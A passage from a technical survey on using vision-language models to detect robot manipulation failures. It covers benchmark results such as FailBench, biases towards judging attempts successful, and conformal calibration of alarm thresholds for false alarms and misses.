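which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. ARMOR adds to it a weighted average of the entropy of the words in the explanation, and stops when another round no longer reduces the total.

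The revisions improved the explanations far more than the verdicts. On simulated failures, verdict accuracy was 89.7% for a version with the two separate outputs but no revision, and 91.7% for the full system. The explanation score, a language model's rating of how well the text matched a reference, rose from 0.46 to 0.72. When Qi and colleagues ran the revisions on a model they hadn't trained to revise, its verdict accuracy fell to 80.3%.

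I-FailSense tiles the frames of a rollout into a single image and gives it to the VLM with the instruction. After fine-tuning the VLM, Grislain and colleagues attached three small classifiers to different layers. Each classifier gets one vote and the VLM's own answer gets two, so that answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it. As with the three prompts, the votes are not independent, because every classifier uses the internal state of the same VLM.

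### Models that return a degree of progress

Reward models come from reinforcement learning, where they score each trial as a policy improves by trial and error. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to take a video of a whole attempt and a description of the task, and return one score from 1 to 5. They chose a graded score after an experiment on three simulated tasks, where policies learned much faster from a VLM's estimate of progress than from its yes-or-no verdict. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to label consistently. The experiment measured how well policies learn, so it doesn't show that a graded score makes a better alarm.

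Lee and colleagues created examples of partial progress by cutting successful videos short. Halfway through a successful rollout, the video so far is the same kind of clip, so a runtime monitor can't treat a low score as a failure.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that returns a progress value between 0 and 1 for every frame, plus a prediction of whether the task is complete. Each value depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so the model can run while the robot is moving. For a successful demonstration of T frames, the training target at frame t is t/T, so "progress" means the share of the demonstration that has passed, even if the hardest part remains.

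This rule gives no target for a failed attempt, where progress may rise and fall. Liang and colleagues therefore show the model two videos and train it to pick the one that better completes the task, which only requires knowing which attempt was better. They also train it on parts of successful videos played backwards, with progress targets that decrease. In one of their examples, the predicted progress climbs as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops sharply when the marker falls.

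Robometer spreads its prediction over ten levels of progress and returns the average. This average can hide uncertainty, because a prediction split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 comes out as 0.5, the same as a confident prediction of 0.5. The model also can't directly measure contact forces or grip firmness, so a slipping object affects the score only once the slip is visible.

The table shows which output of each monitor could be compared with a threshold. Some entries in the last column are possibilities the designers did not test.

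| Monitor | Takes in | Returns | Score for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's VLM | video so far, task, elapsed time and limit | analysis, then "ok" or "failure" | number of prompts that answer "failure" |
| Guardian | task, subtask, images before and after | reasoning, then a verdict | probability of the verdict word |
| ARMOR | video of the attempt | verdict and explanation | failure probability from the classification head |
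| I-FailSense | tiled frames, instruction | verdict | average probability from the three classifiers |
| RoboReward | video of the whole attempt, task | score from 1 to 5 | the score, in five steps |
| Robometer | video so far, instruction | progress and success for each frame | either value, at any frame |

ARMOR's entropy is not in the last column because it measures how confident a prediction is, whether the prediction is failure or success. Failure probabilities of 95% and 5% have the same entropy, so an entropy threshold could not separate failures from successes.

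TOPReward, one of the methods that Liang and colleagues compared with Robometer, already uses the probability of a word as a score. It prompts a VLM to judge whether the video completes the task and takes the log-probability of "true". This may work less well for Guardian, because the model has usually written a paragraph supporting one side before its verdict, so the probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1. Counting votes over three prompts gives only four possible scores, which leaves few choices of threshold.

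Robometer's progress values are the finest-grained, but interpreting them requires the elapsed time, just as Sentinel's prompt does. Liang and colleagues detect failures from inconsistencies in the predicted values over time, such as progress that levels off or oscillates. They don't calibrate for each task, so they don't control the error rate. One option would be to score how far a rollout has fallen behind. If successful rollouts typically reach 0.5 by second 12, a robot at 0.2 then is behind by 0.3. A team could calibrate a threshold on the largest such gap in each rollout.

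## How often vision-language models misjudge robot success

Developers usually test a VLM judge on recordings from the same collection effort that produced its training data. Navasardyan and colleagues released FailBench in September 2026 to measure how well such judges work on other data. It contains 2,197 manipulation attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 are failures. About 75% of the failures happened while a policy or a human operator was trying to do the task. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose or altered a recording of a success.

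Each detector receives the instruction and a recording of the whole attempt, then judges whether the robot succeeded. The 13 detectors are six general-purpose VLMs, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to judge failures. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the outcome labels from the original sources, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. They averaged balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources because the other contains only failures.

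### The best mean score is 0.77

The table shows seven of the detectors, with their mean scores and their scores on four of the sources.

| Detector | Mean of 13 sources | Assembly board | Everyday skills, teleoperated | Bin picking | RoboFAC tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
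| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means that Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector, gets nearly one verdict in four wrong. We can't tell from this score whether false alarms or misses are more common. A monitor that raises false alarms on 10% of successful attempts and misses 36% of failures would score 0.77. So would one with those rates reversed, but it would interrupt more than a third of the attempts that would have succeeded.

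Gemini's score ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source, a wider spread than the gap between it and any of the next six detectors in the overall ranking. The order of the models changes too, as it did between Sentinel's box and cloth tasks. Gemini leads Gemma by 22 points on bin picking and trails it by 11 on the teleoperated everyday skills. (The bin-picking set has only 13 successes, so each one moves a score by almost four points.)

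### When the camera misses the deciding detail

No detector scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the tasks may require knowledge of that particular board, or that the parts may be too small. More generally, their impression from the errors they inspected is that VLMs detect when a robot moves the wrong object but often miss a slipped grasp or a gripper that has closed on nothing. They did not sort the whole benchmark by type of evidence.

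*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of visibility by comparing failures of the same kind in a simulated task. A robot must put a cube in a tray, and in some failures it stops with the cube still in its gripper, hovering above the tray floor. A VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, uses one final image from a low camera in front to judge whether the robot succeeded. When the cube hovered above the tray's rim, the model judged none of 160 failures successful. When the cube was below the rim, which hid the gap under it, the model judged 148 of 160 successful.

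This has an awkward consequence when the policy improves. Guan and colleagues trained the controller on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and compared it with an untrained one:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the VLM passes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an undetected hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

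Far fewer failures went undetected overall, but the same VLM's miss rate on hovers rose to 50% because more of the remaining hovers were below the rim. So a miss rate measured with one version of a policy may be too low for the next.

It's unclear how often this happens with learned policies. Guan and colleagues used a scripted controller with a few adjustable parameters. The VLM's miss rate rose by 18.9 points, 10.3 of which came from refitting the controller to all attempts, good and bad. A neural policy might not show the same pattern.

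### Specialised detectors at home and elsewhere

The five fine-tuned detectors scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest, and two of them scored below that one too. Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the models that the five were fine-tuned from, using the same prompts and images.

| Detector | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward | 0.619 | 0.675 |
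| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| I-FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and I-FailSense are negligible, but the other three detectors lost between four and nine points.

Guardian does much better on its own designers' tests. Pacaud and colleagues report that it judged executed subtasks with 86%, 77% and 85% accuracy on three real-world benchmarks kept out of its training, the same three on which GPT-4o scored 80%, 77% and 79%. FailBench includes two of Pacaud and colleagues' datasets, where Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, close to the published 0.77 and 0.85. The low mean is therefore unlikely to come from a mistake in running the model.

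Guardian beat its base model by 16 and 29 points on those two datasets. Without them, its mean falls to 0.596, below the base model's 0.639. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning made the detector worse outside its own data. But those two datasets are the only ones in FailBench that supply images from the start and end of an attempt, the format Guardian was designed for; the others supply video. FailBench therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar robots and tasks from that of an unfamiliar input format.

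RoboFAC's published accuracy of 80.6% mostly reflects an unbalanced test set, in which 79.7% of the attempts are failures. On a balanced sample of RoboFAC's own tasks, it caught all 30 failures but passed only two of the 30 successes, so as a runtime monitor it would stop nearly every good attempt.

More varied training data can help. When Pacaud and colleagues retrained I-FailSense on their dataset of planning and execution failures, its accuracy rose from 43% to 76% on one unseen benchmark, but by only eight and five points on the other two.

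*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM on about 52,600 recordings. The model takes ten frames and a task instruction, and returns a probability of success in about a quarter of a second. On new recordings from a familiar type of low-cost robot arm, the SO-101, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. On recordings from laboratories and setups outside the robot-specific training, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 79.4% to 78.2%, with identical inputs before and after.

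For a robot that will work in one workcell for years, that seven-point gain may matter more than any average score across unfamiliar laboratories. But some of the gain depends on training on the specific tasks as well as the robot. On two SO-101 tasks that Chen left out of the robot-specific training, the detector scored 92.5% and its base model 91.3%, a difference of one recording out of 80.

### Which way the errors lean

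Navasardyan and colleagues describe a systematic bias towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous, based on the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model they tested. In one failed attempt, the reasoning ends with "success" without resolving its own question of whether a toy is in a drawer or only at its opening. In another, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described the apple as being in the bowl. In a third, some grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views show them still on the table. The model had all three views and labelled the attempt a success.

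Navasardyan and colleagues drew these examples from a small share of one model's errors, which they read without a fixed procedure, and they make no statistical claim. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) similarly reports that a VLM observer in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0 judged 61 of 101 failed runs to be successes.

Other models tend to report failure too often. RoboFAC's detector labels almost everything a failure, as GPT-4o did in Sentinel's cloth task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested VLMs on classifying rollout outcomes and found errors in both directions. Gemini 3.1 reported contact in more than half of the cases where the gripper had touched nothing, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labeled more than half of one policy's successes as failed grasps. A bias towards reporting success is therefore common but not universal, so a team has to measure both error rates for its own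 model and task.

A runtime monitor raises no alarm when its VLM reports success, so a VLM biased towards that verdict will miss failures. If it reviews the fast detector's alarms, it will dismiss some that were right. Changing the prompt can reduce these errors but cause more false alarms. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a VLM that wrongly passed 26.1% of failures in a simulated pick-and-place task. With a revised instruction, it passed none of the failures in the same clips but recognised only 68.8% of successes, so using it as an alarm would have stopped nearly a third of the successful runs.

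Gemma also wrote more when it was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters of reasoning against 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that too little reasoning does not explain the errors. Difficult recordings could produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so testing whether extra reasoning causes errors would require varying its amount on the same recordings. Because longer text takes longer to generate, a monitor's least reliable verdicts would tend to take the longest.

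### Cropping the image and adding a second model

If the deciding detail covers only a few dozen pixels, cropping out the rest of the image might help. Navasardyan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the robot had succeeded. They cropped footage from fixed cameras to that rectangle, left footage from moving cameras uncropped, and asked the usual question.

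With the crop, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 verdicts and spoiled 160, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0015). But half of the net gain came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where balanced accuracy rose by 10.7 points. Across the other twelve sources, the crop corrected 165 verdicts and spoiled 134 (p ≈ 0.08). Leaving out the most favourable source after seeing the results is a harsh test, but the result suggests that a team shouldn't count on the full gain.

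Cropping probably helps by removing distractions. When Gemini chose the region and Gemma made the judgment, cropping raised the mean score from 0.768 to 0.787, and blacking out everything outside the region instead raised it to 0.784. Enlarging the crop to the original image size reduced the benefit, giving a mean of 0.774. Assembly tasks remained difficult, and Gemini scored only 0.59 on them even with cropping.

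As with Sentinel's three prompts, a second judge helps only if it gets different cases wrong from the first. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the error overlap between two detectors by dividing the number of attempts both misjudged by the number at least one misjudged, so 1 means identical errors and 0 means none in common. The mean over all 78 pairs of detectors was 0.28, which they take as a sign that combining models could help.

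That number is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If two detectors each misjudge a share e of the attempts, and their errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is

e² / (2e − e²) = e / (2 − e).

The 13 detectors misjudge about 39% of attempts on average, so the overlap between two detectors' errors expected by chance is 0.24. The observed average is only slightly higher, at 0.28, but pairs vary widely. Two detectors that nearly always answer "failure" had an overlap of 0.82, while pairs in which one favored "failure" and the other "success" had overlaps as low as 0.04.

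The best two models, Gemini and Gemma, misjudge about 26% and 24% of attempts. If their errors were unrelated, their overlap would be 0.14, with both wrong on about 6% of attempts. The actual overlap was 0.27, which implies that both were wrong on about 11%. When Gemini is wrong, Gemma is also wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 24% for unrelated errors.

This helps explain why a majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have scored roughly 0.82. All three were wrong on 134 attempts, about three times as many as expected by chance, and no vote among them can correct those. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55, lower than Gemini alone. Voting also roughly triples the cost of every verdict.

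### Newer models and unfinished attempts

FailBench does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Chen tested four newer commercial models but used only four frames per attempt, while RoboJev had ten frames plus final images from any other cameras. Both sets of recordings come from collections FailBench also sampled, but the selections differ.

| Model | SO-101 arms, 268 attempts | Other laboratories and setups, 459 attempts |
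|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The newer models do very well on the first set but score 14 to 18 points lower on the second. The four-frame limit probably lowers their scores somewhat, because RoboJev's base model scored two points higher on the second set with the fuller input, although its prompt also changed.

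Some videos don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot owners had shared online, and that person could not classify 65 of them as a success or a failure. Chen left those 65 out of the accuracy figures, but a runtime monitor has to judge every rollout, even when the view is poor.

A larger gap for monitoring is that FailBench contains only completed attempts, while a monitor has to judge a robot that is still working. Some evidence suggests that judging unfinished work is harder. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a judge called Thea marked 6.7% of failed checkpoints as successful, but 13.3% of unfinished ones.

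The most detailed test of judgments during execution is RoboPulse++, which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, built from 700 recordings. People marked 2,244 intervals in which the robot was moving closer to completing the task or further away, for instance because it had dropped an object. Four general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised only 7% to 29% of the moments when progress was falling. Specialised progress models did better: Robometer recognised 54%, and versions of another model, Robo-Dopamine, recognised 50% to 57%. (Robo-Dopamine and the benchmark have an author in common.)

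When GPT-5.4 scored each frame in a sequence, its published precision and recall imply that it registered no change at about three quarters of the moments when progress was falling. The low figures for general models therefore don't mean that they usually mistook a setback for progress. A monitor using GPT-5.4's scores could still raise an alarm once enough time had passed, because the robot would appear to be stalled rather than advancing.

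Robometer's alarms would need checking too, because fewer than half of the falls in progress it reported were real. Its advantage was in cases where the robot completed a step and later undid it. It recognised 90% of those falls, compared with 41% for the version of Robo-Dopamine in that comparison. Robometer processes a sequence of frames, while Robo-Dopamine compares two states and can miss that an earlier step was undone.

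The 3,156 recordings in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) should allow stricter tests. They cover two real tasks, with the frames of each mistake marked. Every recording ends in success, so the data can be used to test whether a monitor detects a setback and the recovery from it, but not whether it can predict which setbacks will end in failure.

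Predicting failure in advance has had less attention. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested three families of open VLMs on navigation data. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe or unsafe, but InternVL gave earlier warnings in several configurations. However, navigation is a different problem from handling objects.

Some of the errors in all these tests come from the choice of cutoff. On Chen's second set, Robometer ranked attempts fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, but its balanced accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was only 59.8%. The average gap between RoboJev's predicted success rates and the actual rates grew from 3 percentage points on the SO-101 arms to 15 on the other setups, where its predictions were often too low. A monitor that kept the 0.5 cutoff on those setups would stop some attempts that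 were going well.

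## Turning a language model's verdict into a threshold with a known error rate

If STAC stops too many good rollouts, the team can raise its threshold, but Sentinel's VLM returns only "ok" or "failure" and so has no threshold to raise. The team can rewrite the VLM's prompt or switch models, but it can't predict the false-alarm rate that will result. It can only measure that rate afterwards, which takes more successful rollouts than many robot teams collect.

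### What a clean test of ten rollouts proves

On the real chair task, GPT-4o passed all ten successful rollouts. If its true false-alarm rate were p, and the rollouts were independent, the chance of ten passes in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is 26%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out rates above 26%, but not a rate of 20%. The same calculation gives an upper limit for other results:

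| Successful rollouts tested | False alarms | Measured rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 39% |
| 44 | 3 | 7% | 17% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5% |

The third row is for Claude's majority vote over three prompts on the cloth task. The last row shows that a team needs 59 successes with no false alarms to establish a false-alarm rate of 5% or less, or 93 successes if one false alarm occurs.

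Conformal prediction needs only 19 rollouts to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, because the guarantee applies only to the average over possible sets of calibration rollouts. A particular threshold set from 19 rollouts still has a 38% chance of a true error rate above 5%. But the team can choose the target rate in advance if the VLM returns a score.

### Four kinds of score

The score has to rise as the VLM finds the rollout more likely to fail. There are four common ways to get one:

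| Score | VLM calls per check | Access needed | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | one | token probabilities | rare, unless scores pile up at 0 and 1 |
| Confidence written in the reply | one | text only | common, with 11 values on a 0–10 scale |
| Share of n queries that return "failure" | n | text only | common, with n + 1 values |
| Progress value | one | usually a specialised open model | rare if the output is continuous |

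"Calibrated" can describe either a probability or a threshold. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the rollouts given an 80% chance of failure do fail. A threshold is calibrated if it keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen target. Conformal prediction can calibrate a threshold even if the probabilities are not calibrated, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Chen's RoboJev shows the difference. It reads z₁ and z₀, the raw scores that the network gives to "true" and "false" as the next word, and converts them to a probability of success:

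p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)].

The biases b₀ and b₁ shift the probability towards one answer, and the temperature T, set to 0.9, makes it slightly more extreme. These constants matter if you read p as a probability or use a cutoff of 0.5. They don't affect which rollouts a conformal threshold on 1 − p flags, because changing them keeps the rollouts' scores in the same order.

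The choice of answer word can matter more. *TOPReward* (2026) uses "True" because its probability separated successful from failed attempts more clearly than any other word's, and because it is a single token in the models tested, which avoids having to combine the probabilities of several tokens.

Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities, but the prompt can ask for a confidence rating instead. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a study of VLMs, uses a scale from 0 to 10. The monitor has to combine the rating with the verdict to get a failure score, since "ok" with confidence 9 and "failure" with confidence 9 mean opposite things. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce ties, though it requires token probabilities. It averages the confidences corresponding to the ten digits that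 could follow "0.", weighted by each digit's probability, so a model that gives 60% to "8" and 40% to "9" gets a score of 0.89.

Stated confidence is often too high. In *Vid2Sid* (2026), a VLM recommended changes to close the gap between simulated and real robots. When its confidence was about 90%, 89% of 19 recommendations reduced the error, but at 70% to 80%, only 36% to 53% did. Fitting a rising curve on separate data can correct such a mismatch. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this cut the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Such a curve can't reverse the order of two scores, so it wouldn't help a conformal threshold find more failures.

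The threshold should use the score that ranks rollouts better, but the evidence conflicts on whether that is the token probability or the model's stated confidence. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and measured how well each score ranked correct judgments above incorrect ones. For GPT-4-turbo, the token probability had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 on one dataset and 0.73 on another, while stated confidence had 0.55 on both.

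Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that whether token probability outperforms stated confidence depends on the prompt. They kept each answer fixed and computed its token probability after different prompts, using five language models and four question sets. Token probability averaged an area of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Neither study involved robots or images, so a team should compare both scores on footage of its own robot.

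Querying a model repeatedly doesn't require access to its probabilities, but repeating the same prompt can reproduce the same mistake. Jung and colleagues instead used five prompts, each with five example judgments from a different person, and averaged the model's probabilities. This raised GPT-4-turbo's area from 0.64 to 0.72 on one dataset and from 0.73 to 0.76 on the other. On the first dataset, examples with random labels raised it to 0.71, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt. On the second, random labels made almost no difference.

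*Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu et al., 2026) uses the spread of the scores as well as their average, so an answer that scores well under only one phrasing ranks lower. The conformal guarantee holds for a single score, an average or the paper's combined measure, as long as the team computes it the same way during calibration and use.

Some general VLMs can also provide a progress value. For example, the judge in *OSCAR* (2026) returns a progress score from 0 to 100 along with its success verdict. RoboJev's probability estimates whether the task was complete at the end of the video, so it is not a progress value, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

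*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* compared several uncertainty measures on navigation data. The best setup depended on whether the priority was accuracy, calibrated probabilities or early warning, so a score chosen for its calibration may not give the earliest alarms.

### Calibrating the whole rollout

The procedure is the one for the fast detector, with the VLM's queries in place of the continuous score:

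1. Fix the model version, prompt, camera views, score and query times. Decide in advance what score an unreadable or missing reply gets.
2. Run the VLM on M successful rollouts that played no part in choosing the prompt, with exactly that schedule.
3. Record the highest failure score in each rollout.
4. Set the threshold at the conformal quantile of those M peaks.
5. In use, raise an alarm when any score is strictly above the threshold.

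In an invented example, the box-closing monitor queries the VLM twice per rollout, with five prompts each time. Each score is the share of the five prompts that return "failure". Across 19 successful rollouts, the peak score is 0 in ten, 0.2 in five, 0.4 in three and 0.6 in one.

For a 5% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest peak, 0.6, so an alarm requires at least four of the five prompts to return "failure". For a 10% target, it is the 18th smallest, 0.4, so three prompts are enough. For a 20% target, it is the 16th smallest, which is also 0.4, so the alarm rule is the same as for 10%.

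Because of ties, step 5 raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, one of the 19 calibration rollouts peaks above it. If a score of exactly 0.4 also triggered an alarm, four of the 19 rollouts (21%) would trigger one, and the 10% guarantee would no longer hold.

A bare verdict fits the same procedure if "ok" counts as 0 and "failure" as 1. If the VLM passes all 19 successes, the threshold is 0 and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the VLM answers "failure", as before. If the VLM flags even one success, the 19th smallest peak is 1, which no score can exceed, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Conformal prediction can therefore keep or disable the monitor, but it can't make the VLM less sensitive. The 5% guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, including those that would disable the monitor, so the false-alarm rate of a monitor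 that stays on can still be above 5%.

Calibrating individual queries instead of whole rollouts looks more economical, because each rollout supplies many. But, as with the box-closing robot's 30 checks, the false-alarm rate per rollout can be much higher than the rate per query. With 20 independent queries at 2% each, it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

The same error rate per query could mean an error rate per rollout as low as 2%, if all the errors fell in the same few rollouts, or as high as 40%, if no two fell in the same rollout.

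A team could divide the 5% error rate by the 20 queries in a rollout and aim for 0.25% per query, which keeps the rate for the whole rollout at or below 5% however the errors are related. But a conformal threshold at that level needs at least 399 exchangeable calibration queries. Twenty rollouts would supply 400, but queries from the same rollout don't count as separate cases. Calibrating on each rollout's peak score avoids this problem because each rollout contributes only one score.

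Park and colleagues tested a VLM monitor that applies the any-query rule without a threshold. At each frame of a simulated rollout, Qwen3-VL-8B judged the frames up to that point, and a single "failure" verdict marked the whole rollout as failed. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for their trained fast detector, Hide-and-Seek. Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms, but under this rule every frame is another chance for one.

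The comparison is also uneven, because Hide-and-Seek had a conformal threshold and the VLM did not. The VLM could have had one too, for example on the longest run of consecutive "failure" verdicts. This score needs no extra queries, and a threshold on it could tolerate an isolated error. Speed would still be a problem, since each judgment took 2.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Limiting misses requires failed rollouts

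To bound the miss rate, a team can apply the same reasoning to a separate calibration set of F failed rollouts. It records the peak score in each, sorts the peaks from smallest to largest, and takes the one with rank

j = ⌊(F + 1)β⌋,

where β is the target miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. If the monitor raises an alarm at that score or above, a new failure from the same source goes undetected with probability at most β. With 19 failures and a target of 10%, j is 2, so the threshold is the second smallest peak. A 10% target needs at least nine failed rollouts.

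The thresholds calibrated on successes and on failures may be incompatible. For example, limiting false alarms might require a threshold of at least 0.6, while limiting missed failures might require one of at most 0.4. No single threshold then guarantees both limits. The team can accept more errors of one kind, find a better score, or have the monitor stop the robot above 0.6, stay silent below 0.4 and call a person for scores in between. With the last option, both guarantees hold for the monitor's own decisions, but there is no limit on how often it calls a person.

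*Class-conditional* conformal prediction sets a threshold on one kind of outcome at a time. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, used it to decide when to reword a robot's instructions. They trained a language model to replace a VLA's original instruction with step-by-step ones, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A small network used the first camera images and the task description to predict how much the new instructions would change the success rate. At first, the robot used the new instructions whenever the predicted change was zero or higher.

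Jeong and colleagues then collected cases in which rewording had lowered the success rate, and set the threshold at the conformal quantile of the predictions for those cases alone. With too few harmful cases, the threshold would be infinite and the robot would always keep the original instruction. For a target of 10%, the results were:

| | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Real robot, before | Real robot, after |
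|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases in which the robot used the new instructions | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Helpful cases in which it used them | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

Missed opportunities increased only slightly. But the overall success rate in simulation rose only from 75.0% to 76.0%, so a large drop in one error rate doesn't necessarily make the robot much more successful.

The guarantee depends on how the harmful cases score, not on how common they are. It can therefore still hold when failures become rarer, as they often do when a policy improves. But new harmful cases must resemble those used for calibration. Jeong and colleagues calibrated on altered scenes and instructions like those in their tests, and they limit the guarantee to that distribution. Similarly, a limit on missed failures calibrated mostly on dropped cubes may not hold for cloths that land short of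 the box.

### Calibrating a choice that includes "none of the above"

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates a VLM that judges a robot's plans before the robot carries them out. The robot samples ten plans from its policy, and a world model, which is a network, predicts the camera images that each plan's actions would produce. One VLM describes these predicted outcomes in words. A second VLM receives the instruction, the distinct descriptions and the option "none of the above", and gives each option a probability.

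The calibration data are N complete tasks, each with two or three queries, for which people marked every correct option. The error score of a task is

κ = 1 − min P(y | x),

where x is a query, y is a correct option for that query, and the minimum runs over all correct options in all queries of the task. One correct option with a probability of 0.1 therefore gives the task a score of at least 0.9, however well the other queries went. This is the counterpart of taking the highest failure score in a rollout. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, score language-model planners by their worst step in the same way.

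With 80 calibration tasks and an error target of 15%, the threshold q is the 69th smallest score. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.65, so the cutoff is 0.35, and the instruction is "put the cup in a bin":

- If "left bin" gets 0.90, it is the only option left, and the robot carries out that plan.
- If "left bin" gets 0.48 and "right bin" 0.42, both remain, and the robot asks which one the user wants.
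- If "none of the above" gets 0.80, it is the only option left, and the robot asks a person to take over and correct its motion.

The theorem states that, at each query, the retained set contains all the correct options with probability at least 85%. The proof also shows that, with probability at least 85%, the sets are correct at every query in a new task, because they are all correct whenever the task's worst score is below q. A runtime monitor needs this kind of whole-task guarantee.

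Asking the VLM directly could give misleading scores when an instruction was ambiguous. When the instruction said "my dominant-hand side" and all ten plans put a block in the right-hand hole, the VLM strongly favoured that hole, although the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore asked the VLM first for the possible intentions and their probabilities, and then for the probability of each option under each intention. If the user is equally likely to be left- or right-handed, and "none of the above" gets 0.95 for a left-handed user and 0.05 for a right-handed one, its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to ask the user.

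The method is written in terms of token probabilities, but the main experiments used numbers the VLM wrote in its reply. Token probabilities did worse because they were often biased towards particular options, even after smoothing. This is the opposite of Jung and colleagues' result, though the tasks were very different. Asking the VLM to reason step by step before scoring didn't help. In many cases it rated almost everything as ambiguous, so the robot asked for clarification almost every time.

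Yuan and colleagues report that their method reached the 85% target in simulation and on two real tasks. Each test had 40 scenarios, so reaching the target required 34 correct, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true rate as low as 73%. For the cup task, the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, although the sampled plans were new. This is consistent with the exchangeability assumption but doesn't test unfamiliar wording.

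The benefit was clearest when instructions for the cup were ambiguous. The robot carried out a wrong plan in 8 of 20 trials without calibration and in 2 with calibration and questions. Successes rose from 10 to 13.

Including the right option doesn't ensure that the robot succeeds, because the theorem assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. If the world model predicts that a block will go into the hole but the real block jams, the VLM can choose correctly and the task still fails. The theorem also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. A set that always contains every option satisfies it. Stricter targets make planners ask for help more often, so in CoFineLLM, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the language model to produce smaller sets at the same target.

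### Judges that abstain

Jung and colleagues let a language model withhold its judgment when its confidence falls below a threshold. They look for a threshold at which they can be 90% sure that the remaining judgments agree with people at least 90% of the time.

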